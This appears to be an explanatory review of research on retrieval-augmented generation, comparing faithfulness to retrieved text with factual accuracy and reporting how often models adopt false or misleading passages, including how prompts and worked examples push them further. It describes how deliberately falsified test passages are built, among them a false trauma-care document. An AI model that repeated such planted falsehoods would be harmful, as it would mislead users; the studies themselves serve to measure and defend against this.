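# Faithfulness to Retrieved Text and Susceptibility to Misleading Text in Prompting and Decoding Methods for RAG

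## What does it mean to follow retrieved text, and when is it a mistake?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Before the model answers, the system searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and adds the passages it finds to the question in the model's input. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which connected a language model to a searchable store of text and showed that replacing the store with a newer one updates the system's answers.

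A RAG system can take an answer from the retrieved text, which researchers usually call the context, or from the model's memory, also called parametric knowledge. An answer from memory is the one the model would give from its training alone.

By the end of 2022, Argentina had won three men's football World Cups (1978, 1986 and 2022). In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, a model from Meta, a document listing all three wins and asked how many Argentina had won. LLaMA still answered "Two", in part because its training data was out of date. This is a knowledge conflict, in which the retrieved text and the model's memory support different answers. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of such conflicts.

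Researchers have since developed many methods that make a model follow the text more closely. Prompting methods reword the model's input, and decoding methods change how the model picks each next word. Both push the answer away from memory and towards the document. This is the right direction for the Argentina question, but for other questions the model should rely more on its memory than on the document.

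### Four combinations of right and wrong

For the same question, the retrieved text and the model's memory can each be right or wrong. A newer model's memory may correctly hold "three" while the search step returns a page from 2018 that lists two titles for Argentina. Or both may be wrong, as when the memory holds "two" and a fan site lists four.

| Memory | Retrieved text | Name of the case | What leads to the right answer |
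| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Three | Correction | Following the text |
| Three | Two | Resistance | Keeping to memory |
| Three | Three | Agreement | Either |
| Two | Four | Both wrong | Neither |

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, named the correction, resistance and agreement cases and built a test set, TriState-Bench, around them. They left out the case where the model and the text are both wrong, because the methods they study, which blend the model's predictions with and without the text, cannot address it.

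This problem affects any rule that chooses between the model's remembered answer and the retrieved text's answer. In this example, even a better rule could return only "two" or "four". When both answers are wrong, the system needs another option, such as searching again or declining to answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reply "I don't know" when neither the model's memory nor the retrieved text holds the answer.

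They sorted questions by whether a model could answer from memory, without documents, and whether any of three retrieved Wikipedia passages held the answer, which gives a rough idea of how often each combination occurs. For Llama 3 8B (eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, only the text held the answer for 52% of questions and only the model's memory for 3%. Both held it for 12%, and neither for 32%. These figures overstate how often the text is false, because a passage that doesn't address the question counts the same as one with a wrong answer. On data like this, a method that always favours the text could correct many of the model's answers and spoil few.

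That balance shifts as the model's memory improves, and a model with more right answers in memory can lose more of them by following a bad document. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the answer was in the model's memory but not in the retrieved text for 10% of questions with Llama 2 7B and 18% with the larger Llama 2 13B.

### Faithful answers and accurate answers

An answer is context-faithful if the retrieved text supports it, whether or not it is true, and factually accurate if it is true, whatever its source.

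If the retrieved page correctly gives three titles, "three" is both the faithful answer and the accurate one. If the page wrongly gives two, the faithful answer is "two" but the accurate answer is still "three". As long as the text answers the question, faithfulness and accuracy conflict only when the text is wrong. The model's memory affects which answer it is likely to produce, but not whether the two standards agree.

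Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026), in *OCC-RAG*, illustrate the split between faithful and truthful answers with a passage in which Charles de Gaulle becomes the first president of the United States. Asked who the first US president was, Llama 3.3 70B answered de Gaulle, Llama 3 8B answered George Washington, and Llama 3.2 1B answered Donald Trump. They label these answers "faithful", "truthful" and "hallucination", respectively. Their goal was faithful answers, so they trained OCC-RAG, a family of small models, to disregard memory. The 1.7B version also answered de Gaulle.

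An accuracy score cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out. When the text agrees with what the model already knows, both give the same answer. Some evaluators therefore test grounding in a document and parametric knowledge separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a benchmark for each, though its headline score averages them with two others.

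### Two meanings of "misled"

Researchers use "misled" for two different failures. In one, called false-text acceptance, the model accepts a false document. For example, the retrieved page says Argentina has won two titles, and a model whose memory held "three" answers "two".

Now suppose the page is accurate. It lists Argentina's three titles and then mentions that Brazil has won five, and the model answers "five". The model has taken its answer from the wrong passage, which *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) counts as an "incorrect-match" error.

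Both answers are wrong, but only the one from the false page is faithful, so a faithfulness score rewards accepting false text and penalises misreading. The two errors also need different remedies. Better sources, or some doubt about the page, would help with the false page but not with the misreading of Brazil's five titles. Closer reading would fix that misreading but not the answer from the false page, because the page itself is wrong.

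The output alone often doesn't show which failure occurred. An answer of "two" might come from a false page, from the model misreading a true sentence about the years before 2022, or from an outdated memory that the page didn't override. Telling these apart requires knowing what the page contained, what was in the model's memory, and what was true.

### Making conflicts by swapping names

Real conflicts take a lot of work to collect in bulk, so most researchers create them. The standard method, entity substitution, comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). It starts with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. Software selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaces that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type from elsewhere in the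 dataset.

In one of their examples, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage reports a declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The altered passage and answer key replace Germany with Taiwan. A model that answers "Taiwan" has followed the text, and one that answers "Germany" has relied on its memory.

Applying the recipe to Natural Questions produced the test set that later papers call NQ-Swap. It has about 4,000 items and is still used, for example in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026). *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses the same recipe to produce training data.

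The altered passages are usable but imperfect. Human graders in the 2021 study judged 84% of these substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. When asked to mark the answer in the passage, the graders chose the expected one 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals. *Faithfulness-QA* lists one likely source of problems in its own data, where the software leaves pronouns and abbreviations unchanged, so traces of the old name can remain next to the new one.

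### The memorization ratio

To score models on such data, Longpre and colleagues count how often a model gives the original answer and how often it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

and a lower value means that the model is more faithful to the text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, supply figures for a worked example. With an ordinary prompt, 32.1% of GPT-3.5's answers on altered Natural Questions passages contained the original name and 59.0% contained the substitute. The ratio is 32.1 ÷ (32.1 + 59.0), or 35.2%.

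The ratio excludes the remaining answers, roughly 9%, which matched neither name. This can hide many errors. If a model gave the substitute for 40 passages out of 100, never gave the original, and picked something irrelevant from the other 60, its ratio would be 0 ÷ (0 + 40) = 0, the best possible score, although it misread most of the passages.

The 2021 study found a milder version of this in a model that could answer only by copying a stretch of words from the passage. Memory had almost no influence on its answers, and its memorization ratio was negligible, but it still misread passages. On questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it returned neither the original answer nor the substitute for at least 15% of the altered passages, and for 27% on a set of news questions unlike its training data. In a sample of 40 such answers, 65% were more or less random pieces of the passage.

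A low ratio can also mean that the model had no memorized answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the questions with the lowest scores include some whose original answer the model may never have known. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage. The 2021 filter is looser because it keeps questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, which a model can do without having memorized the answer.

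### One score with two readings

On substituted data, where the correct entity in a passage has been replaced with another, the answer that counts as faithful is false. For example, if a passage has been changed to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, a faithful model repeats that claim. Researchers who use such data explicitly want this result. Shi and colleagues write that a faithful model should produce the replacement entity, and for Zhou and colleagues a completely faithful model has a memorization ratio of zero, which means that it never keeps the true answer.

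After Zhou and colleagues' filter, the model's memory held the true answer to every question and the passage gives a false one, so every item is a resistance case. The 59.0% in the worked example is therefore both a faithfulness score and the rate at which the model accepts false text. A method that lifts it to 80% raises both by 21 points, and we can't tell from the number whether that is an improvement.

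*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) scores the same NQ-Swap items in two ways. The substitute answer in the text counts as correct if the model was instructed to answer strictly from the text, and the original answer counts as correct if the model was instructed to answer truthfully and warned that the text may mislead. Llama 3 8B in an ordinary RAG set-up scored 50.0% with the first instruction and 49.0% with the second.

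Treating the substitute as the right answer can reasonably be defended. When a passage gives a different name from the one a model has memorised, the model is in the same position whether the new name is an error or an update, so a false passage can stand in for a future true one. Some evidence suggests that training on false passages makes a model better at using true ones. When Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages to a model's training data, its accuracy on real, unaltered questions rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on Natural Questions whose answers were absent from training, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on news questions.

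Random swaps are an imperfect stand-in for real updates, though, because they often produce something absurd, which real updates seldom do. The same study also tried swaps across types, such as replacing a date with an organisation. When it replaced a number or date with text, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from its training set. Keeping the original answer in such cases is arguably sound, but it counts as a failure in a faithfulness score.

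When a dataset contains only one kind of conflict, a model can also score well with a crude strategy. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, observe that a model can do well on a test of rejecting wrong text by ignoring all retrieved text. On NQ-Swap, under its usual scoring, the ideal strategy is to always copy from the passage. ClashEval includes questions where the text is right and the model's memory is wrong, as well as the reverse, and it computes accuracy only on questions where at least one of the two is right.

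### Questions about a document and questions about the world

Whether a model should follow the retrieved text depends on the question. Someone who asks what notice period a contract sets wants the period in the contract, even if the model learned a more usual one in training. An editor checking a draft needs to know that the draft gives Argentina two titles. Following the text is never a mistake for such questions, because they ask what the text says.

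Someone who asks how many titles Argentina has won wants a fact about the world, and the retrieved page is only evidence for it. So following the text is a mistake whenever the text is false. Wu, Wu and Zou recall the headlines about Google's AI summaries telling people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. The search had presumably turned up satirical or erroneous pages, so the summaries may have been entirely faithful to the retrieved text.

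Models do not switch cleanly between answering from a passage and answering from memory, even when told which to use. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gave several models passages that agreed or disagreed with their memory, and told them to use either only the passage or only what they already knew. On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. On the passage-only task, it leaned on memory instead, scoring about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. Adding an explanation of the contradiction made the models rely more on the passage, which helped on the passage-only task and hurt on the memory-only one.

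In those experiments, the instruction specified which source the model should follow, but an ordinary question to a RAG system does not. Someone who asks "Who was the first US president?" could want a summary of the de Gaulle passage or a fact about American history, and in a web search they may never have seen the passage.

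## How often do models accept false retrieved text when no special method is used?

Language models often repeat false claims from a document even without a method that pushes them to follow it. These errors are the baseline, and a faithfulness method is responsible only for the errors it adds. Researchers measure the baseline by giving the model a document, a question and an ordinary instruction, without changing how it chooses words. Studies of decoding methods, such as the TriState-Bench study, measure it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

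The relevant cases are the resistance cases, where the model's memory is right and the text is wrong.

### ClashEval's measurements from 2024

Wu and colleagues built ClashEval from 1,294 questions about drug dosages, sports records, news, dates, names and locations. They asked each question first without a document, to learn what the model remembered, and then with an excerpt that contained the answer, either intact or altered. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and rewrote names at three levels of absurdity, such as changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

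The instruction, adapted from two popular RAG libraries, told the model to use the retrieved context to answer the question. Stricter and looser wordings changed the rates. The first three columns of figures cover cases where only the model's memory was right, and the last covers cases where only the retrieved text was right.

| Model | Kept true memory | Accepted false text | Gave neither answer | Followed true text |
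| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a false one about twice as often as Claude Opus, although GPT-4o led a popular chatbot ranking at the time. Llama 3 accepted less false text than GPT-4o but also kept fewer true answers, because a quarter of its answers matched neither source. A model can have a low acceptance rate or a low memorization ratio and still make such errors.

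Wu and colleagues use "context bias" for cases where a model accepts false text over a correct memory, and "prior bias" for cases where it keeps a wrong memory even though the text is right. Prior bias was far rarer than context bias. When the text was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models kept their answer in 4.1% to 7.4% of cases.

The paper also gives Claude Opus a context bias of 15.7%, half the 31.3% in the table. The most likely explanation is a different denominator. The 31.3% is a share of the cases where only memory was right, while 15.7% fits a share of all cases where exactly one source was right, with the two kinds weighted equally. Every bias in the paper's summary is half the matching rate, allowing for rounding. The accuracy figures also fit, since Claude Opus was right in 58.5% of one kind of case and 90.1% of the other, and the paper reports their average,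 74.3%. The paper's formula for context bias would instead give 41.5%, because it counts every wrong answer, including those that match neither source. The 31.3% is the figure to use for how often a model swaps a right answer for the document's false one.

These rates cover only cases where the retrieved text is false. Wu and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with errors, so the rates do not estimate how often a RAG system goes wrong in ordinary use. A single document also gives the model unusually little to compare. When they added four more documents similar to the question, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3% and Claude Opus's from 28.7% to 23.7%. But Claude Opus also followed true text less often, in 77.8% of cases instead of 90.1%.

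### Plausible falsehoods and confident memories

In ClashEval, models were less likely to accept a document's value the further it was from what they expected. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. The correct dose was 30 mg, so GPT-4o's original answer was wrong. A model can judge a figure implausible only by comparing it with what it already believes, which may be wrong, and errors close to the truth are the most likely to be accepted.

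Models also accepted false text less often when they were more confident in their answers from memory. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. They fitted a straight line for each domain and found slopes between −0.1 and −0.45, so a 10-point rise in confidence came with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of following the document. Where the slope was shallowest, even a very confident model could remain easy to mislead.

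How a false passage is written also affects whether models accept it. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models often relied on memory when software swapped a name in a passage. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models can be highly receptive to coherent counter-evidence. Wu and colleagues summarise that work as showing that models can rely heavily on either the text or memory, depending on how the text is framed. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes the earlier reliance on memory to crude substitutions. If that is right, tests that use such substitutions understate how readily models accept well-written false text.

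At the other extreme, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests falsehoods that almost anyone would notice. It pairs each of about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions with several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, written by a language model. In one passage, a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without any passage. With the invented evidence, it chose the false answer that the passage supported 47.5% of the time.

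Ming and colleagues treat the low score as a failure of faithfulness, since people could easily find the supported answer in the passage. As on NQ-Swap, the 47.5% is also the rate at which the model accepted false text. The prompt told the model to use only the information in the passage, so this is not an ordinary baseline. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o accepted false text less often here than in ClashEval, which used a milder one. Differences in format may explain some of the gap, but it is also consistent with absurd claims being easier to reject.

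### Do newer models resist better?

Some newer models resist false text better, but others still accept it most of the time. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested five models on news events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training data ended. They first asked each question without a passage, then supplied a fluent, news-style passage supporting a false answer. On questions the model had first answered correctly, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, adopted the false answer 21.9% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 33.1% of the time. The rate was 63.2% for DeepSeek-V3, 70.0% for Llama 4 Maverick and 74.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

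OpenAI released both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini in 2025, and the gap between them is wider than the gap between the best and worst models in ClashEval. These figures may also understate how often models accept false text under an ordinary RAG instruction, which offers less protection than Lai and Huang's baseline prompt. That prompt included a warning that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed.

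All five models adopted the false answer less often on questions they had answered correctly without retrieved text. On the other questions, they adopted it between 53.8% and 94.0% of the time. ClashEval found a similar pattern using a finer measure, the model's confidence in its own answer.

Smaller open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) often accepted false text when given no instruction about how to use it. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that included an "insufficient information" option. On questions the models had answered correctly without text, a false passage led them to choose the passage's answer in 75.4% of cases.

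In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. They created false documents that argued for wrong answers to advanced questions in health, economics and psychology. One told the reader to drain the chest cavity of a stabbing victim who needed fluid drained from around the heart. They also used items from FaithEval and from the dataset of Xie and colleagues.

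Taken together, the five models chose the document's false answer more than half the time on every dataset except FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models. The samples were small, with at most 50 questions per source before filtering, so the ranking is more informative than the exact rates.

Only about a third of the answers mentioned a conflict between the document and the model's prior knowledge, and those answers were much more likely to be correct. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the false documents in tasks such as updating a hospital's trauma protocol. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Newer models therefore still most often miss subtle errors, which users are also least likely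 to notice.

Jin and colleagues found a similar spread with a different kind of misleading input, mostly worked examples that follow a false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol answered in line with reality in 55.1% of cases. Every other model they tested did so in fewer than half, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was lowest at 13.6%. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be less resistant. Worked examples are not retrieved documents, so the percentages don't carry over to RAG, but the results count against the idea that models with greater general ability are more resistant to misleading text.

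These studies don't show a clear trend over time, because each uses its own questions, passages and instructions. The similar results for Claude Opus in ClashEval (31.3%) and GPT-5.1 in FutureBench two years later (33.1%) therefore don't show that nothing has changed. Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable. The gap between the best and worst model was 31 points in ClashEval and 52 in FutureBench.

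### Errors without a false document

Models can also answer wrongly when the passage is true. Wang and colleagues paired each false passage with a true one about a different year, place or person. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 while the passage correctly gives the wage for 1 January 2016. Given only the true passage, the six models chose the answer from that passage in 29.3% of the cases where they had known the right answer, compared with 75.4% for false passages. The 29.3% is a baseline for misreading, since the true passages contain no falsehood to accept.

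The models erred partly because they failed to notice the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether such a passage applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% of the mismatches. They still chose the wrong figure on 20.3% of the questions where they had judged the passage correctly.

A passage can make models more likely to accept a false claim even when it doesn't contain that claim. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five open-weight models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy. When they placed a passage about some activity outside wind energy before each claim, average acceptance rose from 13.7% to 28.2%, with increases of 8.5 to 22.8 points across the five models. Acceptance of true statements rose only from 88.6% to 88.8%, though it had much less room to rise.

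"Unrelated" is a little too strong for these passages. One false claim was that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes needs changing every 500 hours. The sample passage for this claim describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent complete fluid changes. It contains no evidence about turbines, but the models may have drawn an analogy from it. If so, a retrieved document can mislead a model without stating anything false about the subject of the question, and a fact-checker comparing the answer with the document would find no matching sentence.

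The study tested the closed models on everyday workplace choices with no strictly correct answer, rather than on the wind-energy test, and the text they read influenced them too. After reading about failures in other organisations, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 0.5% of the time, down from 50.5%.

### How much worse can a faithful method make it?

If a model already accepts most false text, a method that makes it follow retrieved text more closely can't raise that rate much. The six models Wang and colleagues tested accepted 75.4% of false passages, so a method that made them follow the text every time could add at most 24.6 points. In FutureBench, o4-mini accepted 21.9%, so the same method could add up to 78.1 points.

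Lai and Huang's results show this limit. One of their prompts told the model to check the passage but use it as the primary basis for the answer. The table shows the prompt's effect on questions that each model had answered correctly without a passage. The last column is the rise divided by the largest possible rise.

| Model | Baseline acceptance | Rise with the prompt | Share of possible rise |
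| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 60.4 points | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 37.3 points | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 16.4 points | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 12.3 points | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 14.9 points | 58% |

The prompt raised o4-mini's acceptance of false text by about five times as many percentage points as Llama 4 Maverick's. As a share of the largest possible increase for each model, the two rises differed by less than a factor of two. A small rise in a model that already accepts most false text is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe. For a model that accepts false text 90% of the time, a five-point rise eliminates half of the cases in which it still rejected the text, compared with a sixteenth for a model that starts at 20%.

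With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o already followed the text in 90.3% of ClashEval's correction cases, so a method that made it always follow the text could fix at most the other 9.7%. The method would also make GPT-4o wrong in the 32.7% of resistance cases where it had kept its true answer. Overall accuracy would therefore rise only if correction cases were more than 3.4 times as common as resistance cases. For Claude Opus, which kept its true answer more often, the threshold is 5.9.

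Some collections easily meet that threshold. In the Natural Questions figures from *Divide-Then-Align*, cases where only the retrieved text held the answer were about 17 times as common as cases where only Llama 3 8B's memory did. A search step that returned more false pages would lower that ratio.

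## How do prompts make a model follow retrieved text, and what happens when the text is false?

Prompting methods need no further training and no access to the model's probabilities, so anyone who can send text to a model can use them. Zhou and colleagues tested two in 2023. One rewords the prompt so that the question is about the passage, and the other starts the prompt with worked examples. Both made GPT-3.5 much more faithful to altered passages. Because those passages were false, the model also gave more wrong answers to questions it could already answer correctly.

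### Five ways to ask the same question

The table applies the five templates to the altered First World War passage, cut down to one sentence.

| Template | What comes before the question | The question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | In April 1917 the United States declared war on Taiwan. | Who did the United States fight in the First World War? |
| Attributed | The same sentence | Who did the United States fight in the First World War based on the given text? |
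| Instruction | An instruction to read the given information and answer the corresponding question, then the same sentence | Who did the United States fight in the First World War? |
| Opinion | Bob said "In April 1917 the United States declared war on Taiwan." | Who did the United States fight in the First World War in Bob's opinion? |
| Combined | The instruction, then Bob's statement | Who did the United States fight in the First World War in Bob's opinion? |

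In the code that Zhou and colleagues released, a script rewords the question by replacing the question mark with "in Bob's opinion?" and puts the passage in quotation marks. The combined template joins the instruction and opinion templates but leaves out "based on the given text".

With the base template, the model can answer from the passage or from memory. Its training data presumably mentioned the war with Germany many times, which may outweigh a single sentence about Taiwan. When the question asks what Bob thinks, the passage is the only evidence, because the training data contained nothing about this Bob. The attributed template narrows the question in a similar way. The instruction template narrows it less, because the question is still about the war. This explanation fits the design, but the experiments recorded only the answers, so they can't confirm what changed inside the model.

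### Worked examples with false answers

Language models can pick up a task from a few solved examples, called demonstrations, in their input. A counterfactual demonstration consists of an altered passage, a question about it and the false answer that the passage supports. For instance, it might pair a passage naming Lyon as the capital of France with the question "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "Lyon". The model then reads the test passage and question in the same format.

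The demonstration uses a false answer because the model could only get that answer by copying from the passage. If the passage were true, copying from it and recalling the fact would lead to the same answer, so the example wouldn't show which of the two the model should do.

For each test question, Zhou and colleagues picked the most similar altered examples using KATE, an existing method. KATE turns each text into a list of numbers and ranks the examples by how close their numbers are to the test question's. The researchers' script includes up to 16 examples, or fewer if the prompt would be too long for the model.

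### What the scores mean for false passages

Zhou and colleagues ran their main test on altered Natural Questions passages, using only questions that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B Chat could answer from memory. GPT-3.5's memorization ratio fell from 35.2% with the base template alone to 3.0% with the combined template and counterfactual demonstrations.

That is close to a perfect score for faithfulness, but on these resistance cases it also means that the model accepted more false text.

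| Wording | Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 answers containing the false name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | None | 59.0% |
| Combined | None | 79.1% |
| Base | True passages and answers | 43.3% |
| Base | Counterfactual | 86.9% |
| Combined | Counterfactual | 90.9% |

On questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without help, 32.1% of its answers still contained the true name when it saw a false passage with the base template alone. With the most faithful prompt, the share fell to about 2.8%, calculated from the 90.9% of answers that contained the false name and the ratio of 3.0%.

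Wording and demonstrations each had a large effect, but their effects overlapped. The combined wording alone added 20.1 points, counterfactual demonstrations alone added 27.9, and the two together added 31.9. With demonstrations already in the prompt, the wording added only 4.0 points, although few cases were left in which the model didn't give the false name. The wording removed about 31% of those cases, compared with 49% of such cases when there were no demonstrations.

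Demonstrations with true passages had the opposite effect, cutting the rate from 59.0% to 43.3%. With the same base wording, the gap between true and counterfactual demonstrations was 43.6 points, more than twice the effect of the combined wording. A developer who adds a few ordinary solved examples to a RAG prompt, perhaps just to set the answer format, may therefore unintentionally make the model less faithful, though this would be an improvement if a retrieved page is false.

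Demonstrations don't always work so predictably. In *Intuitive or Dependent?*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, three handwritten examples. Some paired a false passage with the true answer, and others paired one with its false answer, much like a counterfactual demonstration. The models resisted false passages best when all the examples gave the true answer, but even then they didn't always do better than with no examples. The researchers suggest that the examples may teach a model the form of an answer more than how to weigh evidence.

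Zhou and colleagues also tried their prompts on unaltered passages, where the results barely changed. That is reassuring about ordinary use but provides little evidence about conflicts, where they assume that the retrieved text is reliable. On that assumption, a rise from 59.0% to 90.9% is an improvement, since each swapped name stands in for a correct update. They rely on this assumption instead of testing the prompts on correction cases.

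### Playing an ignorant child or an all-knowing expert

To push models in both directions, Ying and colleagues built KRE, a benchmark of 11,684 multiple-choice items drawn from two reading-comprehension datasets and two commonsense datasets. For reading comprehension, ChatGPT rewrote each passage to support a wrong answer. For example, a paragraph about the Normans of the 10th and 11th centuries became one about the 8th and 9th. For commonsense questions, ChatGPT wrote a short explanation supporting a wrong option.

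Ying and colleagues first asked each model the questions without any text. They then paired the questions it got right with false text (the resistance cases) and the questions it got wrong with true text (the correction cases). They scored the two separately, which Zhou's conflict test could not do.

Two role-play prompts then specified which source the model should use. In the "dependent" role, the model is an "underage individual who has not received any formal education", has almost no knowledge, and must answer only from the context. In the "intuitive" role, it is an all-knowing expert who must not believe anything in the context.

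To measure how much the roles changed a model's answers, Ying and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that followed the text from the share that followed memory. The score runs from −1, when a model always follows the text, to 1, when it always follows memory. The two roles' scores differed by 0.8 for GPT-4, 0.68 for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and only 0.15 for the original LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

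The models used true text best in the dependent role and resisted false text best in the intuitive role. The table shows each model's scores without a role and the average it could reach if it always had the better role for each case.

| Model | Resistance cases right | Correction cases right | Average | Average with the better role each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 88% | 69% | 80% |
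| Bard | 54% | 68% | 61% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 32% | 79% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude | 34% | 57% | 45% | 60% |

The last column is an upper bound that no fixed prompt reaches. To reach it, a system would have to know in advance whether each document was true, in which case it could simply discard the false ones. Ying and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, choosing the role based on how good the search results seem.

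### Later tests of the same prompts

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reran both sets of prompts on newer open-weight models. They used KRE's altered passages from two reading-comprehension datasets, MuSiQue and SQuAD. On altered passages, the "correct" answer is the false one that the passage supports. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompt | Altered MuSiQue | Altered SQuAD | Unaltered MuSiQue | Unaltered SQuAD |
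| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 69.5% | 84.0% | 95.2% |
| Combined opinion and instruction | 70.3% | 73.4% | 83.0% | 96.0% |
| Attributed | 62.8% | 69.5% | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| Role-play | 35.9% | 66.1% | 38.3% | 81.4% |

The combined prompt also raised the share of false answers from Llama, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on these two datasets, but only by 0.5 to 3.9 points, compared with 20.1 points for GPT-3.5. The newer models may need less prompting to follow the text. The tests also differ, because Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer from memory. On those questions, an ordinary prompt leaves more true answers to overturn. On unaltered passages, the combined prompt changed Llama's accuracy by a point or less, much as Zhou and colleagues had found.

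With role-play prompts, Llama's accuracy on unaltered MuSiQue passages fell by more than half, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to refusals to answer. Refusing is a natural response for a model playing a child who knows nothing, though they didn't test whether the character caused it. A low rate of false answers under role-play can therefore mean that the model said nothing useful, not that it resisted the text. With Mistral, role-play raised faithfulness to altered SQuAD passages from 67.2% to 74.6% but lowered it on MuSiQue from 67.6% to 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues also counted how often these prompts make models pick the wrong part of a passage, an error that matters most when comparing the prompts with decoding methods.

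Current models still respond to plain instructions about which source to trust. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that each model had answered correctly without documents and changed one assertion in a supporting passage. A strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they looked mistaken, while a soft one let it override them with its own knowledge. One model that had answered "Tomb Raider" without documents kept that answer under the soft instruction but switched to the passage's false answer, "Uncharted", under the strict one.

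The figures below come from a set of trivia questions and are averaged over three positions of the altered claim in the passage. Search-R1 is a model trained by trial and error to use a search engine.

| Model | False answers, strict | False answers, soft | Accuracy on true passages, strict | Accuracy on true passages, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
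| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 26.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% | 83.0% | 84.2% |

The strict instruction more than doubled the rate of false answers from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 compared with the soft one. Across all fifteen systems, it raised the rate by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points, depending on the dataset. The experiment had no neutral instruction, so part of that gap may come from the soft wording reducing false answers rather than the strict wording increasing them. Softer or more sceptical wording also has limits. Jin and colleagues found that even with a prompt that urged doubt about the passage, Qwen2.5 14B fell from 91.5% to 42.0% on NQ-Swap.

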